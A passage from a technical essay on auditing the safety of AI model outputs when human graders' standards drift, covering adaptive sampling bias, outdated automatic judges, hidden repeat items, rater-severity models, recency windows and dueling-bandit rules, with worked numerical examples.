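| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Reply A's early score is 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, while B's is 0.63, so graders consider A worse. Under the later weights, A scores 0.52 and B scores 0.66, so graders now consider B worse. The order changes when the weight on detail falls below about 0.56. The reversal comes entirely from the change in weights, and having graders compare the two replies directly would not prevent it.

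When graders' standards change, the timing of comparisons affects the ranking. Suppose graders comparing replies A and B pick A as the worse one 80% of the time early on and 20% of the time later. If they compare the pair 40 times early and 10 times late, they pick A in 68% of comparisons on average. With 10 early comparisons and 40 late ones, the figure is 32%.

Adaptive selection can easily produce such imbalances. A rule that selects close matches tends to stop selecting a pair once early results show a clear difference, so the ranking keeps the early standard for that pair. The rule continues to select pairs that looked close, and their results come to reflect the later standard. The combined results may not fit any ranking, even if the graders are consistent at each moment. If graders compare A with B early and the other two pairs late, they will tend to find A worse than B, B worse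 than C, and C worse than A.

Weighting by the selection probabilities recovers each pair's average win rate over the audit, as long as the pair could be selected at every stage. For A and B, that average is 50%, so the ranking would show a tie even though graders had a clear preference both early and late.

*ANACONDA* (2022), a paper on dueling bandits, describes an extreme version of this problem. One option always beats another in the first half of the comparisons and always loses to it in the second. A rule that always chooses the first option does about as well as any other fixed choice, yet it is wrong for the whole second half. The paper therefore compares a rule with the best option at each moment.

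### What an outdated judge costs

An automatic judge's predictions can also become outdated when human standards change. Suppose the auditor built her judge from early grades, so it still predicts failure rates of 1% and 30% after the true rates have risen to 2% and 50%. If she used only its predictions, she would report an overall failure rate of 6.8% instead of 11.6%.

If she also corrects the judge's predictions with properly weighted human grades, the predictions cancel out on average and leave the current human grades, so an outdated judge doesn't bias the estimate.

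Using the outdated judge makes the estimate slightly less precise here. Suppose the auditor gives each of 10,000 outputs a 4% chance of being graded in the second half. For borderline outputs, the average squared difference between the human grade and the prediction rises from 0.25 with an up-to-date judge to 0.29 with the outdated one. The extra 0.04 is the square of the prediction's 20-point error. The standard error of the overall failure rate rises from 1.30 to 1.37 percentage points, which is like losing about one grade in ten. Even the outdated judge is useful, because plain weighting, which ignores the judge, would give a standard error of 1.70 points.

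Simulations by Gao and colleagues support the claim that a bad judge mainly affects precision. The researchers shifted all the judges' scores upward, raised the correlation between the judges' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82, and reversed the judges' response to a hidden factor on about 8% of items. In each test, the intervals kept their nominal coverage, and the method still needed fewer labels than competing methods. However, the judges' faults were constant, and the human standard never changed.

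The loss of precision can be much greater if the judge also controls which outputs people see. Suppose graders begin to count promises of secrecy as failures, as in the earlier self-harm example, and this adds 130 unsafe outputs that the old judge had labelled clear. If the auditor followed an overconfident judge and graded only 32 of the outputs labelled clear, she would miss all 130 in about 59% of audits. When she did find one, it would count for 250 outputs. If she graded 200 of them, she would miss all 130 in only about 4% of audits. The weighted estimate is right on average in both designs, provided all grading uses the new standard.

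*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) adjusts a selection rule to limit the damage from inaccurate uncertainty scores. The adjustment is meant to keep variance no higher than under the original rule or uniform selection. If it is based on early grades, it could become outdated when standards change. Gao and colleagues' rule has a related weakness because it learns from all past human grades without favouring recent ones. If standards change halfway through, much of its evidence at the end still reflects the old standard.

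This protection applies only when human grades provide the correction. *Who Drifted* examines monitoring systems that treat a strong automatic judge's grades as the truth. A cheaper judge scores everything, and the strong judge grades a sample to correct those scores. If the strong judge becomes stricter, the corrected scores reflect its new standard, and the monitor can report a decline in a system that hasn't changed.

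### The closest experiments

No published experiment appears to have compared adaptive and fixed selection of AI outputs while human graders' standards changed. The biases in the running example follow arithmetically from an invented amount of drift, and their size in real audits is unknown.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* comes closest to this problem. It studies systems in which a classifier decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. It compares a routing rule that ignores time with two methods that allow for changes in the person's accuracy. Both methods use a separate rule for each position in the sequence, and one also uses the person's recent record of right and wrong answers.

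In the main test, simulated people labelled photographs, and their accuracy rose and fell like that of three real workers from CIFAR-10H. The table shows the percentage of photographs that the classifier and the person together labelled correctly.

| Worker whose accuracy the simulation followed | Rule that ignores time | Separate rule for each position | Rule that follows recent results |
|---|---|---|---|
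| Worker 454 | 90.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| Worker 1004 | 91.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| Worker 54 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 |

The researchers also replayed the workers' real answers. The rule that followed recent results improved accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance with 200 answers. Most of the improvement came from learning, during training, when each worker's accuracy usually fell. Removing all feedback about recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points in the main test. Feedback mattered more when a worker's accuracy dropped at an unexpected time.

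A further test, closer to safety grading, used tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The simulated expert's accuracy either declined steadily, rose and then fell, or improved with practice. The rule that followed recent results raised accuracy by 0.9 to 1.35 points over the rule that ignored time.

These results show that a selection rule can benefit from accounting for changes in reliability. They don't show what happens when graders adopt a different standard, because every item had a fixed correct label. The simulated people's chance of error also depended only on the time, so borderline items were no more likely to be mislabeled than easy ones. And the researchers measured the accuracy of individual decisions, whereas an audit needs an accurate failure rate or ranking. A system can label more cases correctly and still give a worse estimate of the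 failure rate if its remaining errors all go in the same direction.

*Who Drifted* includes both adaptive sampling and changing standards, but with automatic judges. Its adaptive rule consults the strong judge more often as evidence of a decline builds up. This cost 21% to 28% as much as having the strong judge score everything, compared with 43% for a fixed rule that sent it 30% of items. The adaptive rule was slower to detect a decline, and when the decline was faint it did no better than a fixed rule with the same budget. These comparisons assumed that the strong judge's standard stayed the same. Separate tests changed the judge to see whether the monitor could identify the cause.

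*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) uses annotators' mood and fatigue to choose who should label an item, not which items to label.

The available work on pairwise comparisons is mostly theoretical. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, proved how well a selection rule can perform when preferences switch suddenly or change gradually. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) remarked that researchers had paid little attention to the problem, even though changes in preferences are not uncommon in practice. These papers measure how often a rule chooses options worse than the current best, so an auditor who wants to rank all the outputs, including the bad ones, needs a different measure.

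## Detecting a change of standard and correcting for it

An auditor can avoid some of these errors by changing the order in which graders see the outputs. Measuring how much the graders' standards have changed takes more work, because people have to grade some outputs twice.

### Random order and a constant mix

Showing graders outputs in random order requires no extra grading. If graders read clear outputs every morning and borderline ones every afternoon, fatigue that builds up during the day will affect mainly the borderline grades. Shuffling each day's outputs separately for each grader spreads the effect across clear and borderline outputs. Shuffling doesn't reveal drift, and it doesn't help if the mix of outputs changes from one week to the next.

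The auditor therefore also needs the same mix of strata, models and graders in every period. In the drift example, the adaptive plan's expected estimate was 10.1% instead of 9.2% because all the second-half grades went to borderline outputs. Suppose the auditor keeps that plan's totals but grades 80 clear and 120 borderline outputs in each half. The unsafe rate averages 1.5% among clear outputs (1%, then 2%) and 40% among borderline ones (30%, then 50%), so her expected estimate is now

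0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.2%

and its mean squared error is 0.97 × 10⁻⁴, which is 42% lower than the adaptive plan's 1.67 × 10⁻⁴.

She can also calculate a failure rate for each half, expected to be 6.8% and 11.6%, with standard errors of about 1.2 and 1.5 percentage points. She can then report the rate under the first standard, the last one or the average. Both samples come from the same stored pool, so a large gap between their rates suggests that the grading changed. An ordinary test would detect this much drift in about 68% of audits, with no extra grading.

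This gap, like any rise in the unsafe rate, doesn't show what kind of drift occurred. If the outputs are new each week, it doesn't even show that standards have changed.

### Hidden repeats

An anchor item is an output that people grade more than once during an audit to reveal drift. The kind that requires the least extra grading is a hidden repeat, which goes back to the same grader later without any sign that she has seen it before. Its first grade is already part of the sample, so only the second is additional.

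Suppose graders regrade 40 borderline outputs late in the audit. The unsafe rate for such outputs has risen by 20 points, so about eight grades should change. If all eight go from "safe" to "unsafe", the auditor can use McNemar's exact test, which ignores the unchanged grades and asks how likely such a one-sided split would be if changes in both directions were equally likely. The answer is

2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.008

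If the 40 repeat grades count toward the auditor's 400-grade budget, she can grade only 360 different outputs, and the standard error of the average failure rate rises from 0.99 to about 1.04 points.

The test needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, to reach the usual 5% level. If there are no random changes, it reaches that level in about 84% of audits with a 20-point rise but only 21% with a 10-point rise, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that standards stayed the same.

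Random changes weaken the test further. If twelve grades change to "unsafe" and four change to "safe", the net change is still eight, but the p-value is 0.08. Grades of written answers can be much noisier than that. In *Quality assessment of expert answers to lay questions about cystic fibrosis*, raters graded about 25 answers twice, and the share graded the same both times ranged from 48% to 76%, depending on the rater. The group's average grade stayed the same for 84% of the answers.

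Grade changes mostly towards "unsafe" suggest a lower threshold or a new criterion, and the auditor can read those outputs to see whether they share a feature. Changes in both directions suggest noise, but they don't show whether noise has increased. To find out, she needs some outputs graded twice early in the audit and others graded twice late.

Hidden repeats can miss a change of standard when graders recognise them, because a grader may repeat the old grade to be consistent, as one EvalGen participant did. If graders recognised half of the 40 repeats and kept their old grades for those, the auditor would expect only four changes, and the p-value would be 0.125. A longer gap between the two gradings makes recognition less likely.

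### A recent study with hidden repeats

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used hidden repeats in a study of writing style. Two of the researchers read 1,000 passages containing the phrase "rather than" from language-technology papers published in 2019 and 2026. They labelled each use annoying, legitimate or unsure, without knowing which set of papers it came from. They worked in two batches on different days, and in each batch 40 passages from early in a person's queue reappeared later under new identifiers.

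The first annotator gave 61 of 80 repeats the same label as before, and the second gave 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, and the second changed two to "annoying" and none away. These counts don't suggest that either annotator's standard for "annoying" shifted.

The second annotator found 5.6% of the 2026 uses annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, an increase only just too large to put down to chance. The repeats couldn't reveal this increase because each one fell within a single batch. Repeats that spanned both batches would probably have missed it too, because a rise of 4.4 points changes only three or four labels in 80, which is too few for the exact test to detect. An auditor should therefore spread repeats across the whole audit and use mostly borderline outputs for them.

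The first annotator's rate for 2026 uses hardly changed, from 11.5% to 11.6%, but the annotator's criteria may have. In the first batch, "we" was the subject of the main clause in 17% of the annoying sentences and 12% of the legitimate ones. In the second batch, the figures were 41% and 13%. The researchers checked about 640 grammatical patterns, so the shift could be a coincidence. They had also analysed the first batch before labelling the second, which may have changed what the annotator noticed.

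If passages from every source appear in random order, annotators apply the same mixture of standards to each. Zamaraeva and colleagues argue that drift then shifts labels for all sources alike, so it affects differences between sources less than absolute rates. But a single change in standards can affect some sources more than others, just as it raises the unsafe rate by 20 points among borderline outputs and by 1 point among clear ones. In the researchers' data, the first annotator found none of 143 uses from 2019 annoying in the first batch and four of 100 in the second, while the rate for 2026 uses stayed the same.

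The researchers also recalculated their results within each batch, and the difference between 2019 and 2026 already appeared in the first batch. An auditor can likewise compare two models using only the first period's grades. Safety graders have a rubric, so they may drift less than these annotators, who judged only by their own irritation.

### Anchor items graded by everyone

If all graders grade the same anchors early and late, the auditor can tell whether one grader's standard has changed or the whole team's has. She can also compare their grades with a fixed reference, such as a senior panel's rulings. But shared anchors require more grading than hidden repeats. If four graders each grade ten anchors twice, they give 80 grades, 70 more than the sample needed. With 40 extra grades, hidden repeats would have covered 40 different outputs.

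Ten outputs are also a small sample to draw a conclusion from. All four graders could change their grade for one borderline output from "safe" to "unsafe", and McNemar's test would wrongly count that as four independent changes.

Anchors that are too easy can fail to reveal a change of standard. If the auditor used 40 clear outputs, the 1-point rise in the rate at which graders call such outputs unsafe would leave every grade unchanged in about 67% of audits, even though the graders' threshold had fallen. Easy anchors are better for catching lapses of attention. If graders began to grade 5% of outputs wrongly at random, they would get at least one of 40 easy anchors wrong in 87% of audits.

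Anchors can also fail to reveal a new criterion. In the self-harm example, the 130 replies that promise secrecy are all among the 8,000 clear outputs. If all the anchors are borderline, their grades won't change when graders begin to fail such replies. Even 40 anchors drawn at random from the clear stratum would include none of the 130 in about 52% of audits. Graders who record their reasons can alert the auditor to a new criterion, and she can then add anchors that test it. But those anchors have no early grades, so they can't show how graders would have graded them at the start.

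The anchors can also change. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* describes how test questions may become easier or harder over time because teaching changes or because people have already seen them. In a safety audit, a reply that explains how to exploit a software flaw does less harm once the flaw has been fixed, so a grader who becomes more lenient about it may be applying the same standard to new facts.

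Each anchor should count only once in the failure rate. The auditor can use its first grade in the estimate and keep the later ones for measuring drift. If she pooled every grade, outputs she chose because they were borderline would have too much influence.

### Overlap between graders

Auditors can also have two graders read some of the same outputs during the same period, which shows whether one grader's standard is moving relative to the other's. A second reading of a fifth of the sample takes 80 extra grades. If two graders used to disagree equally often in each direction, but one now fails eight shared outputs that the other passes and passes none that the other fails, their standards have probably diverged.

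Overlap between two graders doesn't show whose standard changed. The first grader may have become stricter or the second more lenient, and only a third grader or an anchor can distinguish the two cases. Overlap also can't detect a shift that both graders share.

Long-standing differences between graders can also hide a small change. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' study, one annotator labelled 91 uses annoying and the other 66, but only 19 uses got that label from both. Each annotator agreed more with their own earlier labels than with the other's. An auditor therefore also needs outputs that more than one grader graded early in the audit, to know how much the graders disagreed before any drift.

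### Regrading early outputs at the end

The option that takes the most work is having graders regrade the outputs from the first half, which takes 200 more grades in the running example. The table compares three ways of measuring the 4.8-point rise in the overall failure rate, assuming that all changed grades go from "safe" to "unsafe".

| Method | Extra grades | Standard error of the measured drift (points) | Chance of detecting it |
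|---|---|---|---|
| Compare separate samples from each half | 0 | 2.0 | 68% |
| Regrade 40 borderline outputs | 40 | 1.3 (borderline outputs only) | 84% |
| Regrade all 200 early outputs | 200 | 1.2 | nearly 100% |

Regrading all the early outputs gives the auditor 400 grades under the last standard and a standard error of 1.1 points for the failure rate. Grading 200 new outputs would give the same precision, but regrading also shows which outputs' grades changed, so she can see whether graders have lowered their threshold or added a criterion.

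She can't do the reverse and regrade late outputs under the first standard, because graders no longer hold it. But she could use the 40 repeats to correct for the change. They show a 20-point rise among borderline outputs, which make up a fifth of the pool, so the failure rate has risen by about 4 points. Half of the grades are late, so she would subtract 2 points from her 9.2% estimate to get 7.2%. The true figure is 6.8%, and the correction is too small because the repeats contain no clear outputs. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.2 points, the same as if she had used only the first half's grades. Here the repeats are more useful for detecting the change than for correcting it.

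Choosing outputs to regrade by their first grade can make graders' standard appear to have changed when it hasn't. Suppose 6.8% of outputs are truly unsafe, and graders keep the same standard but make random errors on 5% of outputs. The auditor regrades 50 outputs first graded "unsafe" and 50 first graded "safe". Many of the "unsafe" grades were errors on safe outputs, so about 21 of those 50 change to "safe". Only about three change from "safe" to "unsafe". McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.0003, and the auditor wrongly concludes that graders have become more lenient. An auditor who regrades only the outputs first graded "unsafe" has the same problem.

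Examiners often check for drift in grading standards by rescoring equal numbers of old answers from each score level. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025), a study for the testing company ETS, shows in simulations that an ordinary paired test then raises far too many false alarms. The test worked properly when the rescored answers had the same mix of scores as the original ones.

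Their solution is to have a second person score some answers in the first period, and to use those scores to measure how much regrading changes when standards stay the same. In the example, a second grader would overturn about 43% of the "unsafe" grades on the same day. If graders also overturn 43% at the end of the audit, there is no sign of drift. The best version of the test compares the late regrades with the early second grades separately for each first grade k, then combines the differences:

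Σ wₖ(late meanₖ − early meanₖ) / √(Σ wₖ² × SEₖ²)

Here wₖ is the share of all original grades that were k, and SEₖ is the standard error of the difference for that grade. A result beyond about ±2 suggests drift.

This test raised false alarms in only about 2% of simulations without drift, however the researchers chose the answers. Across the conditions with drift, it detected the drift 79% of the time on average. It almost always detected shifts as large as one standard deviation of answer quality, but it often missed smaller shifts when only 50 answers were rescored.

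### Models that estimate each grader's severity

Statistical models can use all the grades at once to estimate how each grader's standard changed. The many-facet Rasch model that exam researchers use can include a separate severity for each marker in each period. For a scale of several points, it is

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = 1.7 × (θⱼ − βᵣₜ − dₖ)

P(k) is the chance that an output gets grade k, θⱼ is the harm of output j, βᵣₜ is the severity of grader r in period t, and dₖ is the difficulty of moving from grade k − 1 to grade k. In harm grading, a high β means a lenient grader, because an output needs to be more harmful to get each grade, whereas in exams it means a strict marker, because a pupil needs a better answer to earn each mark. For yes-or-no grades, the formula reduces to the threshold model in the last section, with a separate threshold for each grader and period (and the constant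 1.7, which only changes the scale).

A simpler version replaces βᵣₜ with βᵣ + βₜ, so that all graders' severity changes by the same amount over time. Hoskens and Wilson used a more detailed version, which gives each marker a separate severity for each exam question. An auditor could do the same for each type of harm, but would have fewer grades for each estimate.

Once the auditor has the severities, she can estimate how graders would have scored late outputs under the early standard. In the running example, graders' thresholds fell by about 0.77 on the scale without the 1.7 factor. Raising them by that amount lowers the unsafe rate from 50% to 32% for borderline outputs and from 2% to 0.9% for clear ones. The overall late failure rate falls from 11.6% to 7.1%, close to the true early rate of 6.8%.

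The number of grades needed depends on how hard the outputs are to judge. Suppose the auditor wants to estimate a grader's threshold with a standard error of 0.3, on a scale where the harm of outputs has a standard deviation of 1. If she already knew how harmful each output was, she would need about 15 grades on outputs that the grader fails half the time, 80 on outputs failed 5% of the time, or nearly 400 on outputs failed 1% of the time. She would need this many for every grader in every period.

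### Severity that changes gradually

Ordinary versions of the model estimate each period separately, as if a grader's severity on Tuesday had nothing to do with her severity on Monday. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, links the periods in a Markov process, in which each value depends on the one before:

βᵣₜ ~ N(βᵣ,ₜ₋₁, σᵣ)

In Uto's model, a grader's severity in one period follows a bell curve centred on her severity in the previous period. The curve's standard deviation, σᵣ, is larger for graders who drift more, so it summarises each grader's drift. The default prior puts a typical σᵣ at about 0.14.

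Suppose a grader's threshold, estimated from this week's grades alone, has dropped by 0.6, with a standard error of 0.3. If σᵣ is 0.14, the model attributes most of the drop to noise and estimates a change of about 0.1. If σᵣ, estimated from the grader's record, is 0.5, the model estimates a change of 0.44. This smoothing works well for gradual drift but can hide a sudden change. If the auditor revised the rubric on a known date, she should restart the severity estimates from that date.

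Uto tested the model on simulated scores from 5 or 10 raters, who marked 100 to 500 performances over three or five periods. Linking the periods lowered the average error in the severity estimates by 0.08 when every rater marked every performance and by 0.12 when only two raters marked each one. The benefit is larger with sparse data because the model then relies more on neighbouring periods. The simulated raters drifted exactly as the model assumes.

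Uto also ran a test with real markers. Ten people marked 134 student essays over four days, taking a quarter of the essays each day in random order. Five more people were told to mark the essays in biased ways, and three of these were told to change their severity from day to day. The model recovered the three patterns. It also detected strong drift in one of the ten ordinary markers and fitted the data better than the same model without the link between days.

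These 15 markers produced about 2,000 marks for 134 essays. In the running example, the auditor has only one grade for each of the 400 outputs, which gives the model little information to distinguish an output's harmfulness from its grader's strictness.

### Why the model needs linking items

The Rasch formula contains only the difference between harm and severity. If every late output were 0.5 points more harmful and every grader's threshold were also 0.5 points higher, all the probabilities would be the same. So when early and late outputs differ, we can't tell from the grades alone whether the standards changed or the outputs did.

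An output that people grade in both periods solves this problem because it has only one value of θ. In Uto's test, each marker read the essays in a different random order, so one person might mark an essay on the first day and another might mark it on the third. In an audit, hidden repeats and shared anchors can link the periods, but a handful is rarely enough because each grade is noisy.

Random samples from the same stored pool are equally harmful on average, so they also link the periods, though more weakly. An adaptive design breaks that link. Suppose graders keep the same standard, but the auditor uses proportional sampling in the first half and selects only borderline outputs in the second. The unsafe rate in the queue rises from 6.8% to 30%. A model that assumes equally harmful outputs in each half would attribute much of this rise to stricter graders. Including each output's stratum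 in the model would prevent this mistake, but not a similar one if the late outputs were worse than the early ones within the same stratum.

An automatic judge can score every output in both periods, but it is an imperfect substitute for linking items. The auditor needs to keep the judge's model and prompt the same throughout. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that small choices, such as the wording of a prompt or which model to use, could change results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Even an unchanged judge can't detect a rise in harm that it doesn't recognise. If the model under test began promising secrecy more often and the judge ignored such promises, human grades would rise while the judge's scores stayed the same, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the graders' standard had changed.

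Severity models also work better for some kinds of drift than for others. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, tested Rasch methods on simulated raters. When the effects were at least moderate, the methods were useful for identifying raters whose severity changed or whose scores became more extreme or more middling. They were much worse at identifying practice and fatigue, and found more than half of the affected raters only when the effects were very large. Giving graders the same outputs again is a more direct test, because it shows how often a grader disagrees with herself.

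A criteria change can make the model's severity estimates wrong. If graders begin to fail outputs that promise secrecy but otherwise keep the same standard, a model with one severity for each grader and period will estimate a lower threshold for all outputs. Correcting for that lower threshold would wrongly reduce the estimated unsafe rate among borderline outputs whose grades hadn't changed.

### Feedback to graders

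An auditor could also tell graders when they have become too strict or too lenient, instead of correcting for drift afterwards, but the evidence that this works is weak. Hoskens and Wilson tried to compare markers who received feedback on their severity with a control group, but the comparison failed. They blamed contamination through the team leaders who passed on the feedback. Without a valid control group, their study can't show whether feedback caused the markers' drift towards the mean. The later study of general practice examiners found no clear benefit either.

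An auditor who gives feedback based on failure rates may also be reacting to chance. A grader who fails 7% of outputs in the long run may fail anywhere from about 2% to 12% of a random 100. If she fails 3% one week and the auditor tells her she is too lenient, she may become too strict.

Telling graders how they differ from the team average may bring them closer together, but it won't correct a shift that the whole team shares. If three of four graders have become stricter, this feedback will push the fourth to be stricter too. Feedback on anchors with fixed reference grades avoids this problem, but it can't help with harms that the anchors don't cover. Correcting every grade may also make graders miss more of the rare harms.

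Feedback also changes the grading process, so the auditor should record when she gave it and compare grades before and after. She can no longer use anchors she has discussed with graders to measure drift, because graders now know the expected answers, so she needs a separate set that she never discusses. To find out whether feedback helps, she could give it to some teams and not others, with a different leader for each team, and compare how far each team's grades moved on the undisclosed anchors.

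## Selection rules that follow a changing standard

Some audits need to judge a model by the standard graders hold now. For example, a company that changes its view of self-harm replies partway through an audit may want to know how its model does under the new view before releasing the model. The auditor can then give less weight to old grades and choose outputs whose grades will show what graders currently think.

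### How many old grades to keep

Old grades reflect an old standard, but throwing them away makes the estimate noisier. Suppose the auditor grades randomly chosen outputs, the unsafe rate rises by δ with every grade, and she averages only the latest w grades. If one grade has variance σ², the average has variance σ²/w. Its grades are about w/2 steps old on average, so it lags the current rate by about δw/2. The mean squared error is

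σ²/w + δ²w²/4

This is smallest where its slope, −σ²/w² + δ²w/2, is zero, which gives

w³ = 2σ²/δ²

If the failure rate in the running example rises steadily from 6.8% to 11.6% over 400 grades, instead of jumping at the midpoint, then δ is 0.048/400 = 0.00012 and σ² is about 0.092 × 0.908 = 0.0835. So w³ is about 11.6 million, and the best window is about 226 grades.

| Grades averaged | Standard error (points) | Lag (points) | Typical error (points) |
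|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 50 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Latest 100 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Latest 226 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| All 400 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The best window improves only a little on keeping everything, and a window of 50 is much worse than either. Gradually discounting older grades does no better than the best window. If each grade counts 0.88% less than the next newer one, halving its weight after about 78 grades, the typical error is again 2.4 points. The auditor could also fit a straight line through all 400 grades and use its value at the newest grade. That removes the lag if the drift is steady, but it quadruples the variance, and the typical error is 2.9 points.

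A more precise design should use a shorter window of recent grades. Equal strata make each grade less noisy, so the best window shrinks to about 174 grades and the typical error falls to 1.8 points.

The auditor doesn't know δ in advance, but some methods choose the window from the data. The method in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) starts with the latest observation and lengthens the window as long as a test condition holds. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) proves that the error of its rule is within a constant factor of the error bound for the best window, however large the drift.

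A constant factor matters a lot in a small audit. Under steady drift, the average of the latest 200 grades should exceed the average of all 400 by 1.2 points, but the standard error of that difference is 1.4 points. So a rule that shortened the window only when the evidence of drift was clear would usually keep all 400 grades.

Comparisons between models can often use a longer window. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) applies an adaptive window directly to the difference between two models' error rates. If stricter grading raises two identical models' failure rates by 4.8 points each, the difference stays at zero, so even the oldest grades help estimate it.

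### When the standard changes suddenly

The formula for w assumes steady drift. After a sudden change, the auditor mostly wants the grades made since then, but at first she has too few. If the failure rate jumps from 6.8% to 11.6%, the average of 20 new grades has a standard error of 7.2 percentage points, larger than the 4.8-point jump. She needs about 45 new grades before their average typically estimates the new rate better than the old rate does.

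If she revised the rubric herself, she knows when to restart the estimate. Otherwise, she can use a detector that restarts it when the evidence of a change is strong enough. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a paper on correcting experts' answers, includes two such methods among its baselines. One uses CUSUM, a running total of the evidence for a change.

In a random sample, it takes nearly 200 grades on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of an 11.6% rate over a 6.8% rate, and the audit would be over by then. Among borderline outputs, where the rate jumps from 30% to 50%, reaching the same odds takes only about 34 grades. A detector should therefore track borderline outputs separately, although it would then miss a new criterion that affects only clear outputs.

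### Choosing outputs that show the current standard

Each stratum needs a minimum selection probability in every period. The earlier adaptive plan collected no late grades in the clear stratum. Forty late grades there would reveal a jump in the unsafe rate from 1% to 10%, because the expected number of unsafe grades would rise from 0.4 to about four, but they wouldn't distinguish a 1% rate from 2%.

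She can also retrain the automatic judge on recent grades, but how soon this helps depends on the stratum. For borderline outputs, where the old judge's prediction is 20 points too low, the average of seven recent grades is a better prediction. For clear outputs, where the old prediction is wrong by one point, she would need about 200 recent grades to improve on it. A judge that uses many features of each output needs more data than these simple averages do. To keep the weighted estimate unbiased, she should score each output with a version of the judge that hasn't been trained on that output's grade.

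Borderline outputs that passed early are the most likely to get a different grade now. If graders have only become stricter, about 29% of them would now fail, compared with 1% of the clear outputs that passed. A red team looking for more failures should therefore regrade the borderline passes first. If it had graded 100 borderline outputs early on, regrading the 70 that passed would find about 20 new failures.

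For an estimate, the auditor should choose the repeats at random within each stratum, because choosing them by their first grade can create false signs of drift. Suppose she has 200 early grades, half from each stratum, and can collect 60 more under the new standard. If she regrades 30 outputs from each stratum and adds the average change to her old estimate, the standard error is 2.3 points. If she instead grades 60 new outputs and ignores the old grades, it is 2.7 points. Regrading is more precise here because most grades stay the same, so the old ones are still informative. If many grades changed at random between readings, grading new outputs would be better.

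### Dueling bandits under changing preferences

When preferences change, researchers usually judge a dueling bandit rule by its dynamic regret, which compares its choices with whichever option is best at that moment. If the rule compares options a and b, Saha and Gupta define the regret for that step as

½ × [P(best beats a) + P(best beats b) − 1]

If the model that graders currently consider safest would beat model a 70% of the time and model b 60% of the time, the regret is 0.15. The regret is zero if the rule compares that model with itself.

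Saha and Gupta prove two limits on total regret for K options and T comparisons. If preferences switch S times, total regret grows no faster than

√(SKT)

apart from constants and logarithms. The formula follows from splitting the comparisons into S equal stretches with fixed preferences. Each stretch costs about √(KT/S), and S of them cost √(SKT).

If preferences change gradually, the limit is

V^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

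where V is the total variation, found by taking the largest change in any pair's win rate at each step and adding these up. The exponents come from the same trade-off as the grading window. With the best window, the typical error is proportional to the cube root of the drift per step, which here is V/T. Over T steps, this adds up to T × (V/T)^(1/3) = V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Saha and Gupta also prove that no rule can improve on the growth rate of either limit.

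Their algorithm gives each option a weight that rises when the option wins, and draws options mostly in proportion to their weights. Every option keeps a minimum chance of selection. After each comparison, the algorithm also gives every option a small share of the total weight, so an option that has lost many times can recover quickly if graders start to prefer it.

The √(SKT) limit holds only if the user knows S when setting the algorithm's parameters. Otherwise the limit is S√(KT), which is twice as large when there are four switches. Even the smaller limit is too loose to be much use in a small audit. With ten models, four switches and 400 comparisons, √(SKT) is 126, or 0.32 per comparison, when the most a rule can lose on any comparison is 0.5. With 10,000 comparisons, the limit falls to 0.06 per comparison.

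*ANACONDA* improves on this with an algorithm that doesn't need to know how often preferences change and a limit that counts only changes of winner. In the paper's example with three options, one always wins 55% of its comparisons against each of the others, while the other two swap places after every comparison. The winner therefore stays the same even though preferences change at every step. Saha and Gupta's limit is useless here because S is almost as large as T, while ANACONDA's stays low. *ANACONDA* does assume that at every step some option beats all the others.

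The algorithm compares random pairs from a set of candidates and drops any candidate that has clearly lost. At randomly scheduled times it retests the dropped candidates in case one has become the winner, much as an auditor returns to outputs that passed early. When no good candidates are left, it starts over.

### Why low regret doesn't give a valid estimate

In ANACONDA's three-option example, regret hardly depends on which of the two losing models graders currently consider safer, but a full ranking does depend on it. Once a selection rule has identified the best model, comparing that model with itself adds no regret but yields no information.

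Weighting can correct for unequal selection in principle, but these rules leave very few results for losing models. With ten models, four switches and 10,000 comparisons, the minimum selection probability in Saha and Gupta's algorithm guarantees a given pair of losing models only about three comparisons, so each result would get a weight of about 3,000. ANACONDA drops losing options between trials, so their selection probability is zero during those periods.

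Low regret also doesn't provide a confidence interval for any win rate. An auditor who uses a bandit to find the safest model under the current standard should therefore reserve some comparisons for random pairs throughout the audit and estimate win rates from those.

### Deferring to a person whose accuracy changes

A selection rule can also determine whether to consult a person. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, the ideal rule is to defer to the expert when her current chance of being right is at least as high as the classifier's confidence in its preferred answer. A classifier that is 88% confident would defer to an expert who is right 95% of the time in the morning, but not in the afternoon, when her accuracy has fallen to 80%. If the expert were always better than the classifier, or always worse, tracking her accuracy would not change which cases go to her.

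The system can't observe the expert's accuracy directly. The version that follows recent results receives each case and a record of whether the expert was right on the last case it deferred to her. Someone has to verify her answer to create this record. When the system decides a case alone, it keeps the old record. During training, however, it receives the expert's true result on every case, including those it would have decided itself.

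The researchers also tested the method on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 images. They measured performance as the probability that the system scores an X-ray with a given finding higher than one without it. One simulated expert followed the weekly pattern of a general group of trainee radiologists, and the other followed that of trainees in an emergency department.

| Simulated expert | Rule that ignores time | Separate rule for each time step | Rule that follows recent results |
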